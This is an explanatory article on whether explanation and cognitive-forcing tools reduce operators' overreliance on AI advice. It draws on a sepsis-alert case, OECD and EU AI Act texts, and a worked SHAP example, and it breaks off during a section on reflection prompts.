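# Do tools that help human operators question AI decisions reduce overreliance?

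## Overreliance and the operator's task

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means accepting wrong advice from an AI system. It can happen wherever software makes a recommendation and a person decides, such as when a radiologist reads a scan that a program has already marked, or a caseworker sees a risk score beside a family's file. The operator is the person who uses the system's output at work and can accept, change or reject it. Designers have built features to help operators examine or challenge AI decisions, some by explaining the recommendation and some by prompting doubt about it. The term "questioning tool" covers both kinds. According to a view associated with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, these tools discourage overreliance.

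Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a fairly clear example of the operator's problem. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flashed a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to take the woman's vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were already struggling, and he warned that the usual volume of fluid could overload her and reach her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that would raise her blood pressure without adding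 fluid.

This is Hart's account, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. It is unclear whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been right about the infection while the treatment the protocol called for was wrong for a dialysis patient. Either way, Hart had reason to think the instruction he was given would hurt her.

### Four outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. Each decision therefore ends in one of four ways.

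| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The labels come from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which also reports that overreliance is the most frequent error in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Hart's refusal belongs in the bottom right cell. If he had started the fluids, he would have been in the bottom left. If fluids had been the correct treatment, his refusal would have been underreliance, which delays treatment, and a patient with sepsis may not have time to wait. The nurse at the bedside has to decide without being told which row he is in.

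Appropriate reliance takes up two cells because it describes a pattern across cases. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition: people agree with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagree when it is incorrect. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, use a stricter definition that also requires the person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An operator who accepts everything from a system that is nearly always right will land in the top left cell nearly every time, but automatic approval would produce the same results. Raees and Papangelis class this as compliance with the system, even when the results are good.

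This makes any questioning tool hard to judge. A tool can cut overreliance by making operators suspicious of all advice, but then they also reject more advice that was right. Or it can reassure them about all advice, so they accept more of it, whether right or wrong. Neither change makes them better at telling good advice from bad, and a study that counts only one row of the table cannot reveal the problem.

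The table simplifies in two ways. First, rejecting wrong advice does not supply the right answer. After Hart refused the fluids, somebody still had to think of dopamine. Second, advice is often only partly right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses this complication for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. An answer can contain a sound paragraph followed by an invented one.

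Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other information, including their own judgement, whereas overreliance occurs in a particular case. An operator with a strong automation bias does no harm while the advice is right. Overreliance can occur without the bias, for instance when an operator has doubts but no time to follow them up. The charge nurse's order in Henderson looks like automation bias, but a sceptic would behave in much the same way under a protocol that turns an alert into an order.

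### Reliance is not trust

Trust and reliance are related, but trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. People often blur this distinction by discussing overreliance as if it were too much trust. The distinction goes back at least to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In the model they borrow from social psychology, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

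Circumstances often keep operators from using automated aids they trust. An operator may lack the time to switch an aid on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier research. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the motives that push people towards reliance whatever they feel about the system.

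*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' self-reported trust in an AI system and willingness to rely on it with how often they followed its recommendations. Participants who reported more trust and willingness tended to follow the recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which means the self-reports accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared).

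Even if trust and reliance were perfectly correlated, measuring trust would not reveal overreliance, because people trust a system as a whole but over-rely on it in particular cases. Someone can judge a system's overall quality accurately and still accept its errors and reject its correct answers. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust measurements do not show whether reliance is appropriate. A survey in which clinicians report healthy scepticism towards a tool is therefore weak evidence that they catch its mistakes.

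### From autopilots to AI advice

The study of overreliance began in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines. Its early cases came from transport and industry. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills relied too little on automation and rejected controllers that could have helped them.

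In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these failures, and later researchers kept the names. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so most of the alarms are false and operators stop heeding them. They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator.

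Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team at his hospital are false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients known to be at high risk. His figure is an estimate from one ward, but the false-alarm mechanism he describes is the one from 1997. It also shows why overreliance and underreliance should be discussed together, since nurses can respond to the same alert with either obedience or weariness.

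Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments done by then. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, appeared when operators had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed for their attention. Automation bias led operators to make errors of commission, in which they acted on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they missed a problem because the system raised no alert. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

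That last finding explains much of the interest in questioning tools. If telling operators to be careful does not work, the obvious next step is to change what they see on the screen. The review predates today's AI systems, though, and its conclusion about training may not hold in every setting.

The main difference between AI advice and an autopilot is that the advice is harder to check. A ship's crew can look out of the window to see whether the ship is on course, but a recommendation about a diagnosis or a family is a judgement, and an error in it may surface months later or never. Language models also write fluently even when they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. To see how common overreliance is, they took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures,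 and had three language models label the ones that involved it. The yearly number of these reports rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and overreliance remained a sustained share of all reported incidents. The reports are a poor sample of what happens, since an error that nobody notices produces no report.

### Why the operator comes last

By the time a recommendation reaches an operator, developers have built the system, somebody has tested it and an organisation has bought it. The operator has to catch any errors that remain. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by a large group of oversight researchers, observe that many fields now regard human oversight as "a critical—and perhaps final—safeguard" against the risks of AI. It understandably appeals to governments, which hope to combine an algorithm's consistency with a person's ability to correct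 its errors and notice unusual cases. Green (2021) found this hope in the 41 policy documents he examined for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

The arrangement also determines who takes the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, uses Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs responsibility when a larger system fails. In its example, a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot takes the blame for missing a dangerous drug recommendation, while the chatbot takes none. Green similarly criticizes vendors and agencies that pass accountability down to front-line staff. This is a problem even if operators should answer for their decisions, because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

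The first difficulty for the operator is that the system may be good. Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often adopt AI to get better decisions than human experts make. If that works, then on yes-or-no questions the system will be right more often than the operator when the two disagree. General doubt is therefore a bad guide, and the operator needs a reason specific to the case, as the catheter was for Hart.

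Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, written for product designers, warns that rare mistakes may be harder to detect, so improving a system can make its remaining errors harder to notice. Operators also tend to lose track of what is going on when they stand by as a backup and don't actively control the task.

Modern machine-learning models are also opaque. A model may combine thousands of inputs through millions of learned numbers, and no operator can follow that calculation from patient record to alert. Its accuracy can change over time as conditions diverge from its training data. Lee and See argued two decades ago that people fall back on trust when a machine is too complex to understand fully. The complexity that prevents operators from checking a recommendation therefore gives them a reason to accept it unchecked.

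Operators can sometimes do this task. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified the errors of automated systems, and they describe the research on human oversight as mixed.

### The operator and the affected person

The person an AI decision is about may also want to question it. In Henderson that was the woman with the catheter. The operator and the affected person are easy to tell apart in the case of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA gave banks a score for each client's creditworthiness, and a bank employee formally decided whether to lend, so the employee was the operator and the client was the affected person. According to *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as a fully automated decision in December 2023 because employees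 systematically relied on it and never contested it.

The employee and the client need different things. The employee questions the score before the decision takes effect, sees many applicants, and does not have to live with the result. The client learns of the decision afterwards, knows one case well, and needs notice, reasons and a way to appeal. Green notes that people subject to automated government decisions often get neither notice nor a real chance to inspect and challenge them. That is a serious problem, but a right of appeal does not reduce overreliance when the decision is made. A tool that helps a client contest a refusal also does not necessarily help the employee who is about to issue one. Evidence on whether questioning tools reduce overreliance therefore has to come from operators, or from people doing an operator's task.

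### Interpretability and explanation

Interpretability is how well a person can understand the way a model turns inputs into outputs. It depends on the person as well as the model. Any nurse can understand a checklist that adds one point for fever and one for a racing heart, but a large neural network is much harder to understand, even for the engineers who trained it.

An explanation is information shown with an AI output about why the system produced it. Even a model that nobody fully understands can come with explanations. For a sepsis alert, an explanation might list the vital signs that triggered it. Some nurses want this information. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American about a wearable sensor whose alerts flagged changes in patients' vital signs without specifics. She found the alerts too vague to act on. The hospital stopped using the device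 after a trial of about a year because the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

Fok and Weld describe the hope that explanations will make the AI's decision process easier to understand, and that this understanding will lead the operator to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Either step can fail. If the alert in Henderson had come with the explanation "low blood pressure", Hart would have known what set it off. The explanation would have been accurate, but it would not have mentioned the catheter. To use it well, he would still have had to ask what was missing, and a busier nurse might have taken it as confirmation of the alert. Microsoft's guidance warns designers of a worse case, in which an incorrect explanation still increases the user's trust.

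## What the OECD and regulators expect of these tools

The OECD chapter *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), by Celine Caira, has one sentence on questioning tools and overreliance: "AI tools can help human operators interpret and question complex AI decisions, discouraging overreliance." It doesn't mention the people affected by operators' decisions. It also doesn't mention underreliance, so a tool that made operators distrust every AI decision would still fit the description.

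Caira says only that such tools "can" discourage overreliance. One good example of a tool that helps some operators would be enough to prove that, so the sentence shouldn't be cited as proof that such tools generally discourage overreliance.

Caira doesn't name a tool either. Read literally, "AI tools" would cover only software that is itself AI, such as a second model that generates criticisms of the first one's answer. Many questioning tools are simpler. For example, a screen where a radiologist enters a diagnosis before seeing the program's own needs no extra AI. Caira may have meant to include these simpler tools, but the chapter doesn't make this clear.

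### Where the claim comes from

The sentence belongs to a paragraph about bias and inequality. AI systems can reproduce prejudices from their training data, and Caira's examples include generative tools that produced sexualised images of women while portraying men as professionals. When people accept results with little scrutiny because they look rational and neutral, this automation bias can add to the harm. Caira suggests questioning tools as a way to counter this, then moves on to unequal access to AI resources.

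Bias is hard to catch with such a tool because a caseworker reads one family's file at a time. If risk scores are slightly too high for every family from one neighbourhood, each file may look normal on its own, and the pattern shows up only across hundreds of files. An explanation might help if it listed the neighbourhood as a reason for the score. It would help less if the neighbourhood affected the score indirectly, for instance through which benefits office the family used.

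Caira cites no study for the claim about tools. The two studies on automation bias cited just before it test whether people defer to algorithms, not whether a questioning tool would stop them. *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. It found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert, which makes it awkward support for the point about bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did find automation bias in a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, mainly among people with a little knowledge of AI.

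So the sentence does not report a research finding, and it does not report the judgement of an expert panel either. The chapter does describe one such panel, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which identified nearly 70 possible responses to AI's risks. The members who answered its survey agreed on five as the most important:

- liability rules for harm caused by AI
- a requirement that AI systems disclose that they are AI
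- research on evaluating systems and preventing accidents
- bans on certain uses
- controlled training and deployment of high-risk systems

Tools for operators are not among the five.

The sentence is best read as a staff author's plausible but passing assertion, not as a policy that governments have adopted. The OECD (2024) credits the volume containing the chapter to staff in its digital economy division. Delegates from member countries commented on the volume and a committee cleared it for release, but that does not mean they endorsed each line. The volume was published in May 2024 as the first part of the *Digital Economy Outlook*, a broad survey that also covers wireless networks and virtual reality (OECD, 2024).

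Other parts of the chapter make the claim about tools harder to accept as it stands. Caira writes that developers often cannot explain how a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind today's chatbots, arrived at an output, and calls for better methods of interpreting AI. The claim could still hold for simpler systems, which are easier to explain, but an operator working with a language model may have no reliable account of its reasoning to question.

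### Other OECD texts

A second OECD publication from 2024, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), came out in November. It draws on the same expert group and covers much of the same ground, setting out ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The summary on the OECD's website, *AI's potential futures*, includes opacity among the risks because people struggle to identify and correct harmful behaviour in a system they cannot understand. It recommends that governments fund research on explainability and interpretability, which is easier to defend than a claim that existing explanations change what operators do. The summary does not mention overreliance.

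Another post on the OECD's AI website, about explainable AI (research that tries to make systems' outputs understandable), makes nearly the opposite prediction from Caira's. It says that users who understand a system's logic are more likely to follow its recommendations, whereas in the chapter, understanding leads operators to question the system.

Both can be right, but only if the tool helps people tell good advice from bad. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. The invented figures below show how three different tools might affect an operator's decisions.

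| | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Appropriate decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tool** | 80 | 8 | 82 |
| **Tool that helps tell right from wrong** | 88 | 3 | 95 |
| **Tool that reassures** | 88 | 9 | 89 |
| **Tool that alarms** | 60 | 6 | 64 |

With the discriminating tool, the operator follows 91 recommendations instead of 88 but accepts fewer wrong ones, so the post and the chapter are both correct. Only the post is correct about the reassuring tool. With the alarming tool, overreliance falls from eight cases to six but the operator rejects 20 more correct recommendations, so only the chapter is correct.

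The reassuring tool also produces a better total than no tool, even though it worsens overreliance, because the system is right nine times in ten and accepting more of its recommendations raises the total. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. The total is misleading if the extra wrong recommendation harms a patient and the extra right ones save a few minutes each.

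The OECD's *Using AI in the workplace*, published in March 2024, is more cautious than Caira's chapter. It recommends tools that explain AI decisions but says that some systems may be impossible to explain. It also warns that a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an automated result, may merely rubber-stamp it, much as the bank employees in the SCHUFA case did.

The paper uses OECD surveys of employers and workers, in which four in five workers said AI had improved their performance. The surveys also link training and consultation with better outcomes for workers. They don't show how common rubber-stamping is, because an employee who approved every recommendation from a good system could also truthfully report better performance.

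The transparency principle in the OECD's Recommendation on AI, its most authoritative text on the subject, supports people affected by AI outputs, such as rejected loan applicants, more than operators, such as bank employees. The OECD first adopted the Recommendation, a set of principles that governments have agreed to support, in 2019 and revised it at a meeting of ministers on 3 May 2024. Under the transparency principle, developers and users of AI should provide plain information, where feasible and useful, about the data and logic behind an output so that the people it affects can understand it. People harmed by the output should also get enough information to challenge it. The Recommendation separately calls for human oversight, but the transparency principle contains no assurance that explanations will stop an operator from accepting a bad output.

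### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these expectations into law. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), written shortly before the Act's adoption, identifies transparency, explainability and people's ability to understand and control AI as a central focus of the law.

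Article 13 covers what the provider, usually the developer, must supply. A high-risk system has to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also write instructions that describe the system's capabilities, limitations and expected accuracy and, where applicable, the features that help explain an output. The article does not prescribe a particular kind of explanation, and a provider could meet much of it with good documentation.

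Article 14 is closer to the operator's problem. (The Act itself uses "operator" for companies such as providers and importers, and calls the person at the screen someone to whom an organisation has assigned human oversight.) The provider must design the system so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, this person can:

- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for malfunctions
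- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of any interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Questioning tools would mostly serve the third item, while the fourth lets the operator act on a doubt. Combining them is sensible because doubting a recommendation is of little use to an operator who has to follow it anyway. A separate article requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

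The item on automation bias looks weaker because it relies on awareness, which Parasuraman and Manzey found inadequate as a remedy. An organisation could repeatedly warn its staff about automation bias and see no change in how they treat the system's advice. The Act goes further for one use, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. Two people must then generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This changes the procedure, so it doesn't depend on one person's vigilance, though two people can share the same bias.

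The Act requires oversight to be effective but does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* warned about this kind of gap, arguing that without robust methods for assessing AI systems and their effects on people, the law could lead to rushed and ambiguous implementation, as the EU's data protection regulation had. A provider can show an inspector an explanation panel and an override button much more easily than it can show that operators use them at the right moments.

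Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Doubts from the EU's data protection authority

Many practitioners share the lawmakers' hope. In *AI Explainability*, a collection of expert opinions on rubber-stamping, Ben Dias of the company IAG argues that explainability helps operators understand outputs and "more easily identify outliers and errors". Another panellist, Monteiro, thinks explainability also matters because it reflects values such as autonomy, fairness and due process. That argument would hold even if explanations did not reduce overreliance, because a person refused a benefit might still be owed reasons.

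The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, questions the first argument. In its September 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the EDPS (2025) disputes the common assumption that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight. It argues more broadly that adding a person to the process does not in itself produce better outcomes and is unlikely to prevent wrong or harmful ones, often because of poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. Like Green, the EDPS objects to organisations using the human overseer to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

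The EDPS's remedy is to structure oversight around the system's limitations and the way people interact with its output. The same reasoning applies to tools for questioning AI decisions. A bank could explain every credit score clearly to its employees and still tell them to refuse anyone below a fixed threshold. An employee who spotted an error would then understand why the applicant was being wrongly refused but could not prevent it.

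## How the tools work

Suppose a hospital program estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The baseline, the average risk on the ward, is 0.20, or 20 per cent. One morning the program puts an 81-year-old woman's risk at 0.82 and alerts her nurse, as it does for any risk above 0.50. It calculates the risk from her age, her breathing rate (28 a minute) and her lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

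The alert is wrong for two reasons. The lactate reading of 4.2 is fourteen hours old, and a new sample would come back normal. The woman is also breathing fast because of a drug she took at home, which nobody has entered in her record. A tool could in principle show that the lactate reading is old, because the laboratory stored the time of the sample. No tool can show a drug that isn't in the data, but some tools give the nurse a reason to ask about it.

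This is an invented case, and a real program would use many more inputs, but three are enough to show what each tool does.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution divides the gap between the baseline and the output among the inputs. For this alert it might read:

0.20 (baseline) + 0.30 (lactate) + 0.22 (breathing rate) + 0.10 (age) = 0.82

The nurse would typically see a bar for each input. A widely used way to calculate the bars is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the 0.62 by which the woman's risk exceeds the baseline.

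SHAP calculates lactate's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without lactate. The difference depends on which other inputs the model has, as these invented outputs show.

| Inputs the model has | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Lactate | 0.44 |
| Breathing rate | 0.36 |
| Age | 0.30 |
| Lactate and breathing rate | 0.72 |
| Lactate and age | 0.54 |
| Breathing rate and age | 0.46 |
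| All three | 0.82 |

By itself, lactate raises the risk by 0.24, from 0.20 to 0.44. If the model already has the breathing rate, lactate raises the risk by 0.36, from 0.36 to 0.72, because this model treats high lactate combined with fast breathing as worse than the two added together. The Shapley formula takes a weighted average of these differences:

φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

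Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, s is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every possible S. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is defined as 1.

For lactate, S can be empty, the breathing rate, age, or both. The formula gives these groups weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the sum is:

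(1/3 × 0.24) + (1/6 × 0.36) + (1/6 × 0.24) + (1/3 × 0.36) = 0.30

Adding the three inputs one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, gives six values for how much the risk rises when lactate is added. Their average is 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.22 for breathing rate and 0.10 for age.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

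The attribution could help the nurse find the stale reading. Lactate raised the predicted risk the most, which gives her a reason to open that result first, and the sample time is next to it. But the bar for lactate would be just as long if the sample were ten minutes old. The drug is harder to find because the attribution correctly shows that the breathing rate raised the predicted risk, but not why the woman is breathing fast. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn clinical researchers that SHAP values describe associations in the model, not causes, and that a high value may reflect something nobody measured.

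A nurse who spots the old lactate reading can still misjudge its effect. If she subtracts lactate's 0.30 from 0.82, she gets 0.52, which is above the alert threshold. But the table gives 0.46 for the model without lactate, which is below the threshold. The 0.30 is an average over several combinations of inputs, so subtracting it doesn't show what the model would do without lactate, and few people would guess this from a bar chart.

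LIME, an older attribution method than SHAP, fits a simple additive model that approximates the complicated model for cases close to the patient's. For images, an attribution can be a heat map of the regions that affected the output. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that relied on marks specific to a hospital's X-rays instead of signs of disease. A heat map brightest over one of those marks could quickly show a radiologist the problem.

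### Models simple enough to read

A hospital can use a model that staff can read, instead of explaining a complicated one afterwards. Suppose it replaces the program with a score: three points for lactate above 4, two for a breathing rate above 24 and one for an age above 75, with an alert at four points. The woman scores six. A nurse who doubts the lactate reading can cross out its three points and see that the remaining three points would not trigger an alert. Subtraction gives the right answer here because the score is just the sum of the points.

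The score also has no line for medicines. The nurse can't learn from it that this patient took a drug, but she can see that the score doesn't account for drugs.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reports Rudin's argument that people should avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Miller cautions that with a readable model, operators must still work out the alternatives themselves. Readable models can also be less accurate, since, as Lundberg and Lee note, the most accurate models for large datasets are often complex.

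The main benefit may come before a model is used on the ward. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount how an opaque model rated patients with asthma as less likely to suffer complications. These patients had done well in the data because hospitals treated them aggressively. In a points score, the same mistake would appear as a deduction for asthma, and a doctor reviewing the score would probably object.

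### Counterfactuals, past cases and confidence

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For the alert, it might read, "With a lactate of 2.3 instead of 4.2, the risk would have been 0.49 and there would have been no alert." Software produces it by testing altered versions of the patient's data to find the smallest change that takes the risk below 0.50.

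This counterfactual gives the nurse more reason to check the lactate than a bar chart does, because it shows that the alert depends on a single number. It doesn't show that the number is old. A second counterfactual might give a breathing rate of 16, which would draw the nurse's attention to the breathing but not explain why the patient is breathing at the current rate.

Some counterfactuals are not useful. A program that searches without constraints might find one that makes the patient forty years younger and slightly lowers her lactate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models on clinical questions, cautions that an explanation may have no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive modification. Miller objects more broadly that a counterfactual explains why the system did not choose another option but gives people no reasons to think that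 option might be right.

A tool can also retrieve similar past cases. Suppose it displays the five earlier patients whose age, breathing rate and lactate were closest to the woman's, and four of them had sepsis. The tool matched on her old lactate reading, so it is comparing her with sicker patients, and the four sepsis cases support the alert less than they appear to. The nurse might notice this if the display listed the time of each reading. The drug would appear in the display only by chance, for instance if the fifth patient had taken the same drug and a doctor had recorded it as the cause of a false alarm.

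Confidence displays are easy to misread here because the 0.82 is already a probability, describing the patient's risk. A confidence display shows how far to rely on that figure, perhaps with a range such as 0.74 to 0.88 or the share of similar alerts that proved right. The program treats a lactate of 4.2 the same whether the sample is new or old, so a stale reading doesn't change the range unless designers make the range widen as readings age. They can't make it widen for a drug the program has no record of.

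### Written reasons and cited sources

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose. An assistant might write that the woman's raised lactate and rapid breathing, at her age, suggest sepsis. Some models also produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps before the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes chains of thought from free-text explanations and from highlighting, which marks the words in the input that mattered most.

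Written reasons are much easier to read than Shapley values, but a written reason for this alert would repeat both of its errors. Cited sources help more. If the assistant links its statement about lactate to the laboratory report, the nurse can open the report and see that the sample is fourteen hours old. This is probably the most direct way to discover that the reading is stale, provided she opens the link. How often operators check a source depends partly on how much time and effort it takes.

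A language model may also read free text that a three-input program cannot use. If a paramedic had typed the drug's name into a note, the assistant might have found it. But nobody did, and a citation can support only what the assistant has written, so a nurse could confirm that every link supports the text and still not know about the drug.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes the operator think before seeing or accepting the AI's advice. In one design, the operator has to give a decision first. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes two others, in which the advice appears only after a wait or only when the operator asks for it.

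Suppose the nurse must enter her own estimate of the risk. She reads the chart, goes to the bedside and enters 0.30. The screen then displays the AI's estimate, 0.82. She now has a reason to look for the cause of the gap, and the lactate result is an obvious place to start. Because she had to form her own view, she may also have asked the patient why she was breathing so fast and learned about the drug. The tool would have prompted her to ask, but the information would have come from the patient.

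This depends on how she reaches her estimate. If she glances at the same three numbers and enters 0.80, she repeats both errors and will be reassured because the figures match.

A delay or a request button demands less of the nurse. It gives her time to think but doesn't make her commit to an answer, so she may have no answer of her own to compare with the machine's. She might reasonably spend a thirty-second wait on another patient. Miller criticizes cognitive forcing in general because these designs explain only the machine's recommendation and offer no help with the alternatives.

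### Evaluative AI

Miller's own proposal, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. Miller introduces it by comparing two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and tells you what counts for and against it. At a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster, though choosing an adviser there is easier than working with one on a busy shift.

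Miller's example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible conditions and highlights the three most likely, without choosing among them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine another condition in the same way.

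For the woman on the ward, the screen might list sepsis, heart failure and a drug reaction. Under sepsis, it would show the old lactate reading as evidence in favour, as an attribution does. Unlike an attribution, it would also show evidence against sepsis, such as a normal temperature, which might make the nurse wonder whether the lactate is still high. The drug reaction would have almost no evidence behind it, because the record doesn't mention a drug. It might still prompt the nurse to ask about one, but only if the designers had included drug reactions in the list.

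*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) measures the strength of evidence with a framework called weight of evidence, which compares how common a finding is in people with and without a condition. Suppose 45 per cent of patients with sepsis breathe as fast as this woman, and 20 per cent of patients without it. Fast breathing is then 2.25 times as common in sepsis, and its weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.81. Findings that are more common in patients without sepsis get a negative weight and count against it. The ratio also shows how far a finding should move the risk. Multiplying the baseline odds of 1 to 4 by 2.25 gives odds of 2.25 to 4, which is a risk of 0.36, the table's figure for breathing rate alone.

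Kornowicz built a simpler version for an experiment in which people estimated whether someone's income was above the median. The screen gave no recommendation and showed evidence only when participants clicked one button for the evidence in favour or another for the evidence against. The evidence was SHAP values sorted into two groups, with written descriptions because people in a pretest had not understood the bar charts well. So evaluative AI changes how a system presents evidence, but the evidence can come from the same attribution methods and share their faults. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar tool for photographs of skin lesions, which uses weights of evidence for visual concepts.

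Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the operator has time to explore. A sepsis alert has high stakes, but it may be one of many that day, and the nurse may have only minutes. Slower decisions fit better, such as assessing an infant's risk of cerebral palsy. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian project in which a model estimated that risk from three-minute videos. Standard explanation methods did not satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of the prediction did, because they could compare it with their own assessment of the child. This finding concerns trust and comes from three clinicians and nine infants. It doesn't show that the clinicians would have caught a wrong prediction.

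Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, suggests that AI tools help with the steps leading to a decision and leave any recommendation until late in the process. Zhang developed the idea with pilots who have to divert a flight to another airport. On the ward, such a tool might have reminded staff during the night that the lactate test was due to be repeated. A new result would then have replaced the stale one before any alert appeared.

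### Questions, critics and debates

A "reflection machine" asks the operator questions instead of giving reasons. After the nurse accepts the alert, it might ask which finding would change her mind, or how recent the laboratory results are. The second question leads directly to the stale reading. A question about what else could explain the fast breathing might lead her to the drug, because she can get the answer from the patient. But the designers have to choose questions that suit the case, and a nurse who sees the same question with every alert may soon stop reading it.

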